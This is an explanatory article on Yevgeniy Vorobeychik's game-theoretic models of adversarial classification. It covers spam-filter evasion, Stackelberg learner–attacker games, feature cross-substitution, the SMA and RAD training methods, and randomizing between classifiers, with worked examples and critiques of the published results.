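# Yevgeniy Vorobeychik's game-theoretic modeling of adversarial classification

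## Setting up the game between a classifier and its attacker

Yevgeniy Vorobeychik is a computer scientist who applies game theory and optimization to security and machine learning. According to his faculty page, Washington University in St. Louis' *Yevgeniy Vorobeychik*, he joined the university in 2018 after five years at Vanderbilt University. At Vanderbilt, he and Bo Li began a series of papers on classifiers that people try to evade.

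A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A spam filter sorts emails into spam and legitimate mail, and a malware detector sorts files into malicious and benign. Developers usually build classifiers like these with machine learning. They collect past examples, label each one malicious or benign, and run an algorithm that finds a rule separating the two. This method relies on future inputs resembling past ones, but spammers change their emails to get past the filter. Once a filter starts blocking emails that contain the word "free", they misspell it or pad the message with words from ordinary correspondence. An evasion attack is a change of this kind, made to an input after training so that the classifier mislabels it.

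The usual remedy is to retrain the filter periodically on fresh data. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), called this a weak solution, because evasion is quick and retraining requires people to label many new emails. If the labels are crowdsourced, spammers can corrupt those too. Learning methods built for data that drift over time are also not enough, because they do not allow the drift to depend on the classifier itself, as Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). The alternative is to treat the learner (the party that trains and deploys the classifier) and the attacker (the party that alters malicious inputs to get them past it) as players in a game, and look for the classifier that does best after the attacker has responded.

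### What an ordinary classifier minimizes

The learner describes each input by a list of numbers called features. For email, there is often one binary feature per word in the vocabulary, equal to 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the words present to get a score f(x) = w·x. Li and Vorobeychik label an input +1 (malicious) if its score is above 0 and −1 (benign) otherwise.

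Training means choosing the weights w that minimize a loss over the labeled examples:

L(w) = Σᵢ l(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + δ‖w‖

Here yᵢ is the true label of example i, and l penalizes scores that are wrong or only barely right. The last term penalizes large weights to keep the classifier from fitting chance patterns in the training data. A common choice for l is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which is zero only when the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1.

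The classifier can err in two ways. A false negative is a spam email that gets through, and a false positive is a legitimate email that the filter blocks. Users mind false positives far more, and Dalvi and colleagues penalized them 10, 100 or 1,000 times as heavily in their experiments. This asymmetry matters because a filter can always stop more evasions by blocking email more readily, but it then blocks more legitimate email too.

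### Three earlier models of the attacker

Dalvi and colleagues gave both players explicit payoffs. Their attacker earns a fixed gain for each spam email that gets through, incurs a penalty for every feature it changes, and alters an email only if the total penalty is less than the gain. The learner uses naive Bayes, a simple statistical filter that adds up the evidence from each word. The analysis covers one round of attack and reply. The attacker assumes that the learner expects no tampering and computes the lowest-penalty change that gets each blocked email past the filter. The learner anticipates these changes. For each incoming email, it adds up the probabilities of all the original spam emails that the attacker would have turned into this one, and uses the total in deciding whether to flag it.

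They tried this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. With the false-positive penalty at 10, the plain filter missed 94 of the spam emails. It missed all 481 when an attacker could add up to 20 words to each email. Under the same attack, the revised filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. It helped less against synonym swaps, reducing misses from 408 to 164. These are large effects, but the simulated attacker follows exactly the plan that the revised filter is designed to counter.

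Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, objected that each player in Dalvi and colleagues' game adapts only once. Dalvi and colleagues did run repeated rounds in one experiment, with an attacker who kept treating the filter as naive Bayes. In the version where spammers added words, the game never settled. Spammers filled their messages with words that had looked innocent in the previous round, so the filter stopped treating those words as signs of honest mail. Spammers then dropped them, and the words looked innocent again.

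The attacker in this model also knows the filter completely, which Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered unrealistic. Their attacker sends messages to a test account and observes which ones the filter blocks. It doesn't need to reconstruct the whole filter, only to find an email that the filter labels benign and that departs as little as possible from the one it prefers to send. With binary features, even this is hard to do exactly. But if every change counts equally, a simple procedure finds an email with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a manageable number of queries. The attacker starts from an email that passes and works back toward the preferred one, undoing single changes or replacing two changes with one, for as long as the result still gets through.

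Lowd and Meek tested an optimized version of the attack on filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In the completed runs, the attacker's cost was never more than 50% above the lowest possible, and in over half of them it was within 17%. An attacker choosing among the 1,000 most common English words in the data needed a median of about 25,000 queries against naive Bayes, which rose to about 261,000 with a 23,000-word dictionary. In 16% of the naive Bayes runs, the attacker could not start because no swap of words in the body of the email changed the filter's classification. A spammer can therefore find a low-cost evasion without inside knowledge of the filter, but has to send many emails to do it.

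The remaining choice was the order of moves. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, let the learner move first. This makes the interaction a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others see it and respond. The attacker plays a best response, the move that serves it best given the learner's classifier. The learner anticipates this response and picks the classifier with the lowest loss against it. If several responses are equally good for the attacker, the learner plans for the one that would give the classifier the highest loss.

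The main alternative is a game of simultaneous moves, whose solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player gains by changing alone. Brückner and Scheffer argued that this equilibrium is a poor guide when attackers can probe the filter before they act, or when the game has more than one equilibrium. But a model in which the defender commits first assumes a fully informed attacker. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) conceded in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* that this assumption is usually pessimistic, since email providers do not publish their defenses in full.

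Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on small samples of the oldest emails in four collections, then tested them on later mail in chronological order, without simulating an attacker. Their best Stackelberg filter beat a standard linear classifier, the support vector machine, in 69 statistically significant comparisons and lost in 6. Against a filter from the simultaneous-move game, it won only 16 and lost 14. The results support modeling the attacker much more clearly than they support any particular order of moves. The test is closer to real use than a simulation, but it cannot separate spammers' reactions from ordinary changes in what people write.

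### The Li–Vorobeychik game

Brückner and Scheffer's method needs features that can take any numerical value, so it doesn't suit binary features such as whether a word appears in an email. Li and Vorobeychik kept the Stackelberg order but used an attacker like Lowd and Meek's, who can work with binary features.

The learner moves first and picks a classifier g. Next comes the question of what the attackers want, and Li and Vorobeychik read the answer off the training data. They treat every malicious example as the ideal instance of a separate attacker, meaning the input that this attacker would use if no classifier stood in the way. A training set with 1,000 spam emails therefore yields 1,000 attackers, who all respond to the same classifier independently. Each looks for a replacement x′ for the ideal instance xᴬ by solving

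minimize c(x′, xᴬ) subject to g(x′) = −1

The cost function c measures what the attacker loses by departing from the ideal instance. The 2014 version has a query budget, which caps how many times the attacker can test the classifier, and a cost budget, which caps how far the attacker will depart from the ideal instance. Queries are limited because each test means sending real email, and departures are limited because an email without its sales pitch is useless even if it arrives. If the attacker finds no email within the cost budget that passes the filter, it sends the ideal instance unchanged and the filter catches it.

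For c, the starting point is the weighted distance that Lowd and Meek had proposed:

c(x′, xᴬ) = Σᵢ aᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᴬᵢ|

With binary features, adding or removing word i costs aᵢ, and the name of the product would have a higher cost than a filler word. The formula is crude because it counts replacing "cash" with "money" as two changes, although the message stays the same. Li and Vorobeychik addressed this flaw by modeling feature cross-substitution, the replacement of one feature with another that serves equally well. In a later overview, *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), Vorobeychik described the field's cost functions as highly stylized and noted that distance fails to capture real constraints, such as keeping a malicious payload working.

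The fullest statement of the game is Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*. It drops the query budget and gives the attacker full knowledge of the classifier, including the scores. It also adds a second kind of attacker, who does not stop at the threshold but keeps changing the email as long as each change lowers the score by more than it costs. Whatever the attacker's rule, write O(w, xᵢ) for the input that the attacker sends in place of xᵢ when the classifier has weights w. The learner then minimizes the adversarial risk:

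L_A(w) = Σ l(f(xᵢ), −1) over benign examples + Σ l(f(O(w, xᵢ)), +1) over malicious examples + δ‖w‖

This loss differs from the ordinary training loss only in replacing each malicious example with the attacker's response. Honest senders do not react. The problem is difficult because w appears in both the score and the attacker's response in the second sum, so changing the weights also changes the data. Li and Vorobeychik built an optimization program for this problem, the Stackelberg game multi-adversary model (SMA), which is restricted to linear classifiers.

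### An example with four words

Suppose that an attacker's ideal email contains "free", "winner" and "prize". Each word added or deleted costs 1, and the cost budget is 2. The classifier has weights 2, 1 and 1 for these words and −3 for "meeting", a word typical of office mail. The ideal email scores 4, so the filter blocks it. No single change is enough: deleting "free" leaves a score of 2, and adding "meeting" leaves 1. Making both changes brings the score to −1, and the email passes at cost 2. (Deleting "winner" in place of "free" would leave exactly 0 and also pass at cost 2. Under Brückner and Scheffer's rule for ties, the learner plans for the −1.)

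The learner might respond by weakening the weight on "meeting" to −1. With two changes, the attacker can now get the score no lower than 1. Evasion would take three changes, which is over budget, so the attacker sends the ideal email and the filter catches it. But the filter now also blocks an honest email containing "free" and "meeting", perhaps from a colleague asking who is free on Tuesday, because its score has risen from −1 to 1.

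This trade was a bad one, and the learner did not have to make it. Keeping −3 for "meeting" and raising "winner" and "prize" to 2 each also pushes the cost of evasion to 3, while the colleague's email stays at −1. For a training set of just these two emails, with hinge loss and no penalty on large weights, the figures are:

| Weights for free, winner, prize, meeting | Cost of cheapest evasion | Training loss | Adversarial risk |
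|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, −3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 1, −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 2, −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Adversarial risk distinguishes the top row from the bottom row, which ordinary training cannot do. The risk is lower for the classifier that spreads its evidence evenly, because deleting one word does not help the attacker much.

Some conflicts remain whatever weights the learner chooses. An honest email containing "winner", "prize" and "meeting" is identical to what the attacker sends after deleting "free" and adding "meeting", so any classifier that lets one through lets the other through. The colleague's email is safe because it is three changes away from the ideal instance, which exceeds the attacker's budget. The budget therefore determines which honest mail is at risk. A budget of 3 would make the filter's task impossible, because the attacker could delete all three words and the remaining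 email would score 0 under any weights.

### Why the game need not be zero-sum

In a zero-sum game, one player's loss is exactly the other's gain, so the learner should prepare for whatever does the most damage. Spam filtering is not zero-sum, even though the players are in conflict. Blocking an honest email hurts the learner without helping the spammer, and each altered word carries a penalty for the spammer that doesn't benefit the learner. Brückner and Scheffer made the same point about fraud, where the profit from a stolen account is not the inverse of an email provider's goal of catching spam with almost no false positives.

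The choice of loss function widens the gap. In the four-word example, the attacker gets through equally well with a score of 0 or −1, yet the hinge loss is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. An attacker modeled as maximizing the learner's loss would therefore prefer −1, while a spammer would have no preference. This is why Li and Vorobeychik called zero-sum models overly conservative, particularly with losses such as the hinge that overstate the number of errors. Brückner and Scheffer's tests give their view some support, since the best Stackelberg filter won 48 significant comparisons against a version that assumed a loss-maximizing attacker, and lost 9.

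Whether the game is zero-sum can matter less than it first appears. Dritsoula and colleagues also rejected the zero-sum assumption as too pessimistic, then showed that their own game was strategically equivalent to a zero-sum one. Vorobeychik's view seems to have softened. In his 2023 overview, he discussed strategic classification, where people such as college applicants adapt to a selection rule, and was unconvinced by the argument that this problem is different because it is not zero-sum. He wrote that maximizing error is only a proxy for what attackers want, but that it has been an effective one.

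### What the learner has to know

Li and Vorobeychik explicitly assume that the attacker's response is known, which means the learner must have a correct model of the attacker's cost function and budget. This is a strong assumption, since spammers don't disclose either. In the four-word example, a learner who assumed a budget of 1 would have judged the original weights safe, because the lowest-cost evasion costs 2, and the attacker would have evaded the classifier.

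They also assume that the training data reflect what attackers want, which holds if the spammers who wrote those emails were not yet trying to evade a filter. Dalvi and colleagues needed a similar condition, that nobody had tampered with the training set. But most spam that a company can collect today was written with some earlier filter in mind, and an email that already contains a compromise is not an ideal instance. The learner would then measure every cost from the wrong starting point, and might treat a change as a costly disguise when it actually brings the email closer to what the spammer wanted to send.

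## Training a classifier when the attacker can substitute features

Even a learner who knows the ideal instance will misjudge the attacker if it prices changes wrongly. To stop the distance cost from charging twice for a swap of synonyms, Li and Vorobeychik in their 2014 paper gave each feature i an equivalence class Fᵢ, the set of features that serve the attacker equally well. For a word, the class might hold its synonyms and its misspellings, such as "claerance" for "clearance". The new cost function is

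c(x′, xᴬ) = Σᵢ min aᵢ |x′ⱼ − xᴬᵢ|, with the minimum over features j in Fᵢ that the attacker has changed

A feature adds nothing to the cost if some changed member of its class now has the value that the feature had in the ideal email. Take an ideal email that contains "cash" but not "money", and swap the two. "Money" is now present, as "cash" was, so the term for "cash" is 0. "Cash" is now absent, as "money" was, so the term for "money" is 0 as well. With unit weights, the swap costs 0, against 2 under the distance cost. Four such swaps would cost 8 under the distance cost, which exceeds a budget of 5. Under the new one they are free, and the attacker still has the whole budget for other changes. (Taken literally, the formula has a quirk. If the ideal email contains both words and the attacker deletes one, the cost is 2, more than the distance cost of 1.)

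The best filter in the four-word example fails when the attacker can swap words without using any budget. Its weights of 2 each for "free", "winner" and "prize" stopped an attacker with a budget of 2. But if the attacker writes "complimentary", "champion" and "award" instead, and the filter gives those words no weight, the score falls from 6 to 0 and the email passes.

### Why dropping features helps the attacker

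Developers routinely discard features that do little to separate the two classes, because a classifier with fewer features is less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. Li and Vorobeychik argued that this practice is dangerous when someone is trying to evade the classifier. An attacker can replace a word that a text filter counts with a synonym that it ignores, which removes the original word's effect on the score. The fewer words the filter keeps, the more likely it is that a suspicious word has an ignored synonym.

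To measure the effect, they ranked features by how differently each one occurs in malicious and benign examples, trained a classifier on the top few, and then added more. They repeated each test on five splits of the data.

| Data set | Training / test examples per split | Class balance | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 3,172 / 2,000 | Equal spam and legitimate mail | 5 to 1,000 |
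| Ling-spam | 1,158 / 289 | Five legitimate emails per spam email | 5 to 500 |
| UCI internet advertisements | 476 / 119 | Four advertisements per non-advertisement | 5 to 200 |

Li and Vorobeychik tested naive Bayes, a neural network, and linear and nonlinear support vector machines. The simulated attacker used an extended form of Lowd and Meek's search and could change up to two letters in a word. They reported that the number of features that gave the lowest error tended to rise under attack, with either cost function. When much of the traffic was malicious, evasion could account for most of the error. In the 2018 journal version, they also allowed changes of three or four letters, and the error rose further.

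The evidence for the shift in the best number of features is weaker than that for the rise in error. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the 2014 paper, one reviewer saw no shift in most of the plots and wondered whether the effect existed. The authors replied that the error curve without an attacker often has a long flat stretch, and that they had taken the smallest number of features at which it reaches its minimum. On a flat curve, though, a tiny change in error can move the minimum a long way. The authors also conceded that in some cases evasion did not change the number chosen.

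Another reviewer suspected that substitution might matter only for text. The reply gave an example from Unix commands. "cp file1 file2" and "cat file1 > file2" both copy a file, so an attacker can easily evade a detector that learns to flag one of them by using the other.

### Learning on whole classes of words

The simplest remedy is equivalence-based classification, in which the learner replaces each class of interchangeable features with a single feature that equals 1 if any member of the class is present. Swapping "cash" for "money" in an email then doesn't change the filter's input.

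On the Enron data, this method often beat both versions of Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg method by a wide margin. It did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, where even an ordinary SVM had a fairly low error rate. Li and Vorobeychik attribute the difference to the data. One likely reason is that merging words discards information, since "cash" and "money" may not be equally common in spam. That loss is hard to offset where evasion does little damage. The method also protects only against swaps the learner has listed in advance.

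### Computing the learner's best linear classifier

SMA leaves the features separate and searches for weights that do well after the attackers respond. The learner solves

minimize α Σ max(0, 1 + w·xᵢ) over benign examples + (1 − α) Σ max(0, 1 − w·x̃ᵢ) over malicious examples + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where x̃ᵢ is attacker i's best response to w, and α sets the importance of false positives relative to false negatives. The last term is an l1 penalty, which drives many weights to exactly zero. SMA therefore also prunes features, but only where the gain in simplicity outweighs the loss from evasion. On Ling-spam, the solutions kept more nonzero weights as the attacker's query budget grew.

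This is a two-level problem, because each x̃ᵢ is itself the solution to an optimization problem that depends on w. Li and Vorobeychik turned it into a single program by listing the possible attacks T₁, T₂ and so on. A binary variable zₐᵢ equals 1 if attacker i uses attack a, and a binary variable rₐ equals 1 if the filter passes attack a. Writing cₐᵢ for the cost of attack a to attacker i, and M for a very large constant, the main constraints are:

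- Σₐ zₐᵢ = 1, so each attacker selects exactly one attack.
- (2rₐ − 1) w·Tₐ ≤ 0, which ties rₐ to the sign of the attack's score.
- Σₐ zₐᵢ cₐᵢ ≤ c_bᵢ + M(1 − r_b) for every attack b, so the selected attack costs no more than any attack that passes. For a blocked attack, M makes the constraint irrelevant.

If the selected attack exceeds the cost budget, the ideal instance takes its place. Standard substitutions remove the products of variables, which leaves a mixed-integer linear program, a type of problem that optimization software can solve if it is small enough. (The published program reverses the signs of the paper's own statement of the learner's problem, so a positive score there means benign. The constraints above keep positive for malicious.)

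The authors told the reviewers that this program has on the order of m·2ⁿ constraints for m malicious examples and n features. With 30 features, there are over a billion possible emails. The authors used two shortcuts. First, they grouped the malicious examples into 100 clusters and treated the average of each cluster as one attacker's ideal instance. In their tests, 80 to 100 clusters gave nearly the best error rate. Second, they used constraint generation, which starts with a few random attacks and solves the program for those alone. It then computes each attacker's response to the resulting weights, adds the responses to the list and solves again, repeating until no new attacks appear.

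### A missing constraint

The fuller program that Li and Vorobeychik printed in 2018 fails to require that the selected attack pass the filter. It requires only that the attack's cost be no higher than that of any attack that passes. With the original weights in the four-word example (2, 1, 1 and −3), the lowest evasion cost is 2. Deleting only "free" has a cost of 1 and leaves a score of 2, so the filter blocks the email. If that email is on the list of attacks, the program can select it and record no loss, even though the attacker would actually get through and the adversarial risk is 2.

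Adding the constraint zₐᵢ ≤ rₐ would close the gap, together with a "give up" option that costs just above the budget, for attackers who have no evasion within it. The authors' code may well have included something similar. The error rates they reported do not depend on it, because they tested the finished classifiers against a separately simulated attacker. But in the 2018 paper they also described SMA as computing an optimal solution, which the printed program does not support. In the 2014 paper they had claimed only a local optimum, which is easier to defend given the clustering and the approximate search for attacks.

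### When two attacks are equally good

SMA also breaks ties in the learner's favor. The weights and the attack selections are variables in the same minimization, so when two attacks are equally good for the attacker, the program selects the one with the lower loss for the learner. Under the original weights in the four-word example, the attacker's two best evasions are tied and give the learner hinge losses of 1 and 2. SMA counts the loss as 1, while Brückner and Scheffer's rule counts it as 2. Optimization researchers call these the optimistic and pessimistic versions of the problem.

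Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, took the pessimistic version further. Their learner solves

min over w of max over θ in S(w) of F(w, θ)

where F is the learner's loss, θ describes the distribution from which the attacker draws its emails, and S(w) is the set of choices that are best for the attacker. Brückner and Scheffer had the same rule on paper, but their other assumptions guaranteed the attacker a single best response, so the rule never had anything to decide. Benfield and colleagues dropped those assumptions. On spam and fake reviews, their classifiers predicted later data more accurately than Brückner and Scheffer's.

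The treatment of ties probably does not explain the improvement, since the paper also changes how the attacker produces data and how the learner solves the problem. Its proof that ties exist uses two values of θ that generate exactly the same emails, so the learner's loss is the same for both.

The same doubt applies to the extension in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025), where the learner predicts a number such as a house price. A seller might understate the distance to the nearest station to push the valuation toward a target, and the model rules out implausible lies by limiting how dissimilar the altered data can be from the original. The altered data affect both players only through the predicted price. For a given set of weights, all of a seller's equally good lies lead to the same prediction, so the learner's loss is the same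 whichever one the seller tells. Ties matter more in Li and Vorobeychik's game, where equally easy evasions can cause the learner different losses.

### How SMA performed, and at what scale

Li and Vorobeychik compared SMA with an ordinary SVM and with two versions of Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg prediction game, one using linear loss and the other logistic loss. They ran the comparison on all three data sets, once with cost and query budgets of 5 each and once with a cost budget of 20 and a query budget of 10. SMA had the lowest error throughout, usually by a large margin.

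The comparison is biased toward SMA, however, because the simulated attacker was the kind SMA was trained against, while the Stackelberg baselines were trained against a different kind. Brückner and Scheffer's own tests on later mail had no such bias, and Li and Vorobeychik did not test SMA that way.

The 2014 paper also said that the shortcuts let SMA scale to "realistic problem instances". But Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, wrote that SMA could handle only 10 to 30 features, which is too few words for a realistic spam filter. The limit is also awkward for the method's argument, since getting down to 30 features requires the kind of pruning that the first half of the 2014 paper warns against.

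### Retraining on the attacker's responses

Li and colleagues proposed a much simpler procedure, RAD (Retraining with ADversarial examples):

1. Train a classifier on the current data.
2. For each original malicious example, compute the attacker's response to this classifier.
3. Add every response that is not already in the data, labeled malicious.
4. Repeat until there is nothing new to add.

RAD changes only the training data, so it works with any learning algorithm and any attacker model that can produce a response. Vorobeychik later noted that the responses could come from a model of human evaders.

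In the four-word example, the original filter lets through an email containing "winner", "prize" and "meeting". RAD adds this email to the data as malicious and trains again. Weights of 2, 2, 2 and −3 fit all three emails with no loss. The ideal email scores 6, the evasion scores 1 and the colleague's email scores −1. If training produces these weights, the attacker has no evasion within the budget of 2 and returns to the ideal email. That email is already in the data, so the loop ends. RAD has then found the best filter in the earlier table without solving a two-level problem.

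The theoretical case for RAD rests on a short argument. Let Nᵢ be the set of responses that RAD has added for malicious example i, and let ŵ be the final weights. The final training loss is

L_RAD(ŵ) = Σ l(f(xᵢ), −1) over benign examples + Σ [l(f(xᵢ), +1) + Σ l(f(x), +1) over x in Nᵢ] over malicious examples + δ‖ŵ‖

RAD stops only when the attacker's response to ŵ is already in the data for every malicious example. Every term of the adversarial risk L_A(ŵ) therefore appears in L_RAD(ŵ) too. The training loss may contain other terms, but losses are never negative, so

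min L_A(w) ≤ L_A(ŵ) ≤ L_RAD(ŵ)

In the paper's terms, RAD minimizes an upper bound on the optimal adversarial risk. The right-hand inequality is more useful to a developer because it means the final training loss is an upper bound on the trained classifier's adversarial risk. In the four-word example, the final training loss is 0, so the adversarial risk must also be 0.

Li and colleagues set out several conditions on this guarantee. The loop must end, which it always does when the number of possible inputs is finite, as with binary features. It must also keep every example it adds, so the guarantee no longer applies if a developer deletes or reweights some of them to restore the balance between spam and legitimate mail. Nor does it apply to deep-learning methods that replace the original examples with altered ones. Finally, the computed response must be the attacker's true best response,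 because a real attacker who finds a better one may get past a filter that wasn't trained on it.

That last condition is hard to meet because finding the attacker's best attack is computationally intractable in general. Li and colleagues used a search that changes one randomly chosen feature at a time, keeps changes that help the attacker, and restarts from several random points. They proved a looser bound that allows for the chance that every restart misses the best attack. In their tests, this chance fell quickly as they added restarts.

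The bound also does not show how close RAD comes to the best possible classifier. If a malicious example has evaded the filter in ten ways, it contributes eleven terms to the training loss but only one to the adversarial risk, so the two can be far apart. The evidence for RAD's accuracy is therefore mostly experimental. When the loop ran to completion, it took between 5 and 20 rounds. On Enron data with 30 binary features, RAD was much faster than SMA and did nearly as well on the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged emails that are spam with the share of spam that the filter catches. Li and colleagues also used RAD with 2,000 email features and on images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels. Although the added examples tilt the training data toward the malicious class, accuracy without an attacker was never significantly worse than with ordinary training.

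### When the learner has the wrong attacker in mind

RAD still needs a model of the attacker, which Li and Vorobeychik called an important challenge for all such methods. They reported in the 2018 journal version that RAD remained considerably robust when the model was wrong. In the tests that Li and colleagues had described in 2016, the learner trained against an attacker whose costs grow exponentially with distance from the ideal instance. The actual attacker had either quadratic costs or equivalence-based costs, which assign zero cost to swapping synonyms, and RAD still blocked most of the attacks. The equivalence-based test is more demanding because the learner had prepared for an attacker for whom every swap has a cost. But both tests changed only the cost formula, and the simulated attacker still optimized against the filter in the way that RAD assumes.

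A learner can also overestimate the attacker. Benfield and colleagues tested their regression model on the quality scores of 4,898 wines and the prices of 414 houses, after falsifying a tenth of the test examples. They varied how many training examples the modeled attacker could alter and how far. The error was lowest when the modeled attacker could slightly alter just one wine or two houses. As the number of altered examples grew, the error rose until it was about as high as that of ordinary regression, which ignores the attacker. The exact optimum deserves little weight, because they chose it using the test results and their loss function counts a single altered wine as heavily as all the unaltered ones combined.

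## Deciding whether to randomize between classifiers

SMA and RAD both produce a single fixed classifier, which attackers can study for as long as it stays in use. The learner could instead train several classifiers and draw one at random for each incoming email. Even a spammer who knows all of them cannot tell which one will classify the next message, but the learner will sometimes use a classifier that is not its best. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) worked out when the learner should randomize.

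### Copying a filter from its decisions

Vorobeychik and Li first proved that if the learner can efficiently train a single fixed classifier, an attacker can efficiently reverse engineer it. The attacker does this by building a close copy from examples of the classifier's decisions.

To prove this, let H be the set of classifiers the learner considers, such as all linear classifiers on a given vocabulary. H is efficiently learnable if some algorithm can get within ε of the lowest error in H, with probability at least 1 − δ, on any source of labeled data. The data and computing time it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. Suppose the learner has picked a classifier ĥ from H. The attacker collects emails, labels each one with ĥ's decision and runs the algorithm on them. Since ĥ fits these labels perfectly, the lowest error in H is now 0. The algorithm therefore returns, with probability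 at least 1 − δ, a classifier that disagrees with ĥ on at most a fraction ε of emails. The attacker's task is easier than the learner's, because H may contain no classifier that fits the true labels.

Vorobeychik and Li tested this on the Enron emails, with an attacker who used the same learning algorithm as the filter. The attacker's copies matched the filter much more closely when both used support vector machines than when both used naive Bayes. They attribute this largely to the SVM being the better algorithm, which helps the attacker as well as the filter.

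The guarantee covers the copy's average accuracy, but a spammer needs only one email that passes the filter. That email may look unlike ordinary mail, and a copy that agrees with the filter on 99% of ordinary mail can still be wrong about it. The proof lets the attacker choose the source of the examples, so a spammer who can submit test emails could collect the filter's decisions on variants of the ideal instance and build a copy that is accurate on average over those variants. But a search for the lowest-cost evasion tends to end up on the copy's mistakes, so the spammer would still have to test the result on the real filter. Lowd and Meek's query counts are a better guide to the effort a single evasion takes.

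### Two classifiers and a coin

Now suppose the learner has two classifiers with error rates e₁ and e₂, the second being the more accurate, and they disagree on a share D of inputs. For each input, the learner uses the first with probability p and the second otherwise. No amount of data lets the attacker copy this scheme perfectly. Where the classifiers disagree, the attacker can do no better than predict the answer of the likelier one, which is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). The unavoidable error is therefore

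D · min(p, 1 − p)

Suppose two classifiers answer a yes-or-no question with error rates e₁ = 0.10 and e₂ = 0.05, and they disagree on a fraction D = 0.12 of inputs. Exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so out of 1,000 inputs, the first alone is wrong on 85, the second alone on 35, and both on 15. If the learner picks each classifier with equal probability, the attacker's copy has an error of 0.06, but the learner's own error rises to 0.075, from 0.05 with the second classifier alone.

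In the baseline version of the problem, the learner gives a weight β to secrecy and chooses p to maximize

β · D · min(p, 1 − p) − (1 − β) · (p·e₁ + (1 − p)·e₂)

As p rises from 0 to 1/2, the attacker's error and the learner's error each rise at a constant rate, so the best p in this range is either 0 or 1/2. Beyond 1/2, both terms get worse for the learner. The best choice is even odds if βD > (1 − β)(e₁ − e₂), and the better classifier alone if the inequality is reversed. In the example, randomizing is better once β exceeds 0.05/0.17, or about 0.29. Vorobeychik and Li had expected the odds to shift gradually toward the better classifier as its advantage grew.

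The weight β is hard to set because the baseline doesn't model how much harm a poor copy prevents. Vorobeychik and Li therefore modeled the attacks directly.

### Targeted attacks

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses one of the two classifiers and crafts an input that is certain to evade it. If the learner draws the other classifier, the attack works only when the two classifiers agree on that input, and Vorobeychik and Li set the chance of this at 1 − D. An attack on the first classifier then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)D, and one on the second with probability 1 − pD. The attacker does best by targeting the classifier the learner is more likely to use, so the learner should choose p = 1/2 however accurate the classifiers are. In the example, this reduces the learner's error under attack only from 1 to 0.94.

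Randomizing gives less protection when the classifiers are more accurate. Two classifiers can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so D is at most e₁ + e₂. If both had an error of 0.01, D could be no more than 0.02, and the attack would succeed at least 99% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li did not therefore recommend bad classifiers. Low accuracy would not be enough to make the classifiers disagree, since two poor classifiers may make the same mistakes.

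The figure of 0.94 depends on treating a crafted input like an ordinary one, although a crafted input is designed so that the targeted classifier gets it wrong. In 1,000 ordinary inputs, the first classifier gets 100 wrong and the second gets 50 wrong, but they share only 15 of these errors, which is 15% of the first classifier's errors and 30% of the second's. If crafted inputs carried over at those rates, the learner would do best to use the first classifier about 55% of the time, and the attack would succeed about 62% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li noted their simplification and said it made no difference to the analysis. But it changes the size of the benefit, and it leaves the even odds unchanged only if attacks carry over equally well in both directions. The real rates may well be higher than 15% and 30%, because deleting the most suspicious words from an email probably lowers its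 score under both classifiers.

An attacker could also look for an input that fools both classifiers, which would succeed whatever the odds of using each one. Vorobeychik and Li mentioned this possibility but left it out of the analysis because they could not say how hard such an input would be to find. In the Li–Vorobeychik game, the cost budget could stop some spammers from doing this, since fooling two filters can take more changes than fooling one. The randomization model has no cost function, so it does not capture this benefit. It is also limited to two classifiers. With three or more, the attacker may do better by copying the classifiers' majority vote than by copying any single classifier, and the formula for the unavoidable error no longer holds.

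### Indiscriminate attacks

An indiscriminate attacker tampers with a broad range of inputs without tailoring any of them. In the simplest version, the attack causes errors on a share f of inputs, whichever classifier is in use. The learner's error is then

f + (1 − f) · (p·e₁ + (1 − p)·e₂)

With f = 0.3, the better classifier alone has an error of 0.335, and choosing between the two with equal probability raises the error to 0.3525. Randomizing doesn't stop any attacks here, and it lowers accuracy on inputs the attacker hasn't changed.

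Randomizing can help, however, when the better classifier is easier to attack and the attacker always targets the classifier more likely to be used, because it can draw attacks toward the worse one. If attacks on the worse classifier succeed on 30% of inputs, randomizing is the better choice once attacks on the better classifier succeed on more than about 31.8%. Vorobeychik and Li expected the two rates to be nearly equal in practice, but in this example a gap of less than two percentage points changes which choice is best. If the attacker instead maximizes the learner's error, randomizing would not divert the attacks, and using the better classifier alone would again be best.

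Vorobeychik and Li placed spam closer to indiscriminate attacks, while they placed spear phishing, in which criminals write an email for a particular victim, closer to targeted ones. But every spammer in the Li–Vorobeychik game tailors an email to the filter, which makes the attack targeted by this definition. Whether a spam filter should randomize therefore depends on which description of spammers is right.

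### Randomizing under a limit on resources

A learner often cannot act on every suspicious input. A bank's fraud team, for instance, can investigate only so many transactions a day. In *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings*, Li and Vorobeychik (2015) separated learning from the operational decision of which inputs to act on. They used learning to infer what attackers prefer to send. They then chose a probability q(x) of acting on each possible input x, such as by inspecting it, taking into account both the resource limit and the attackers' responses.

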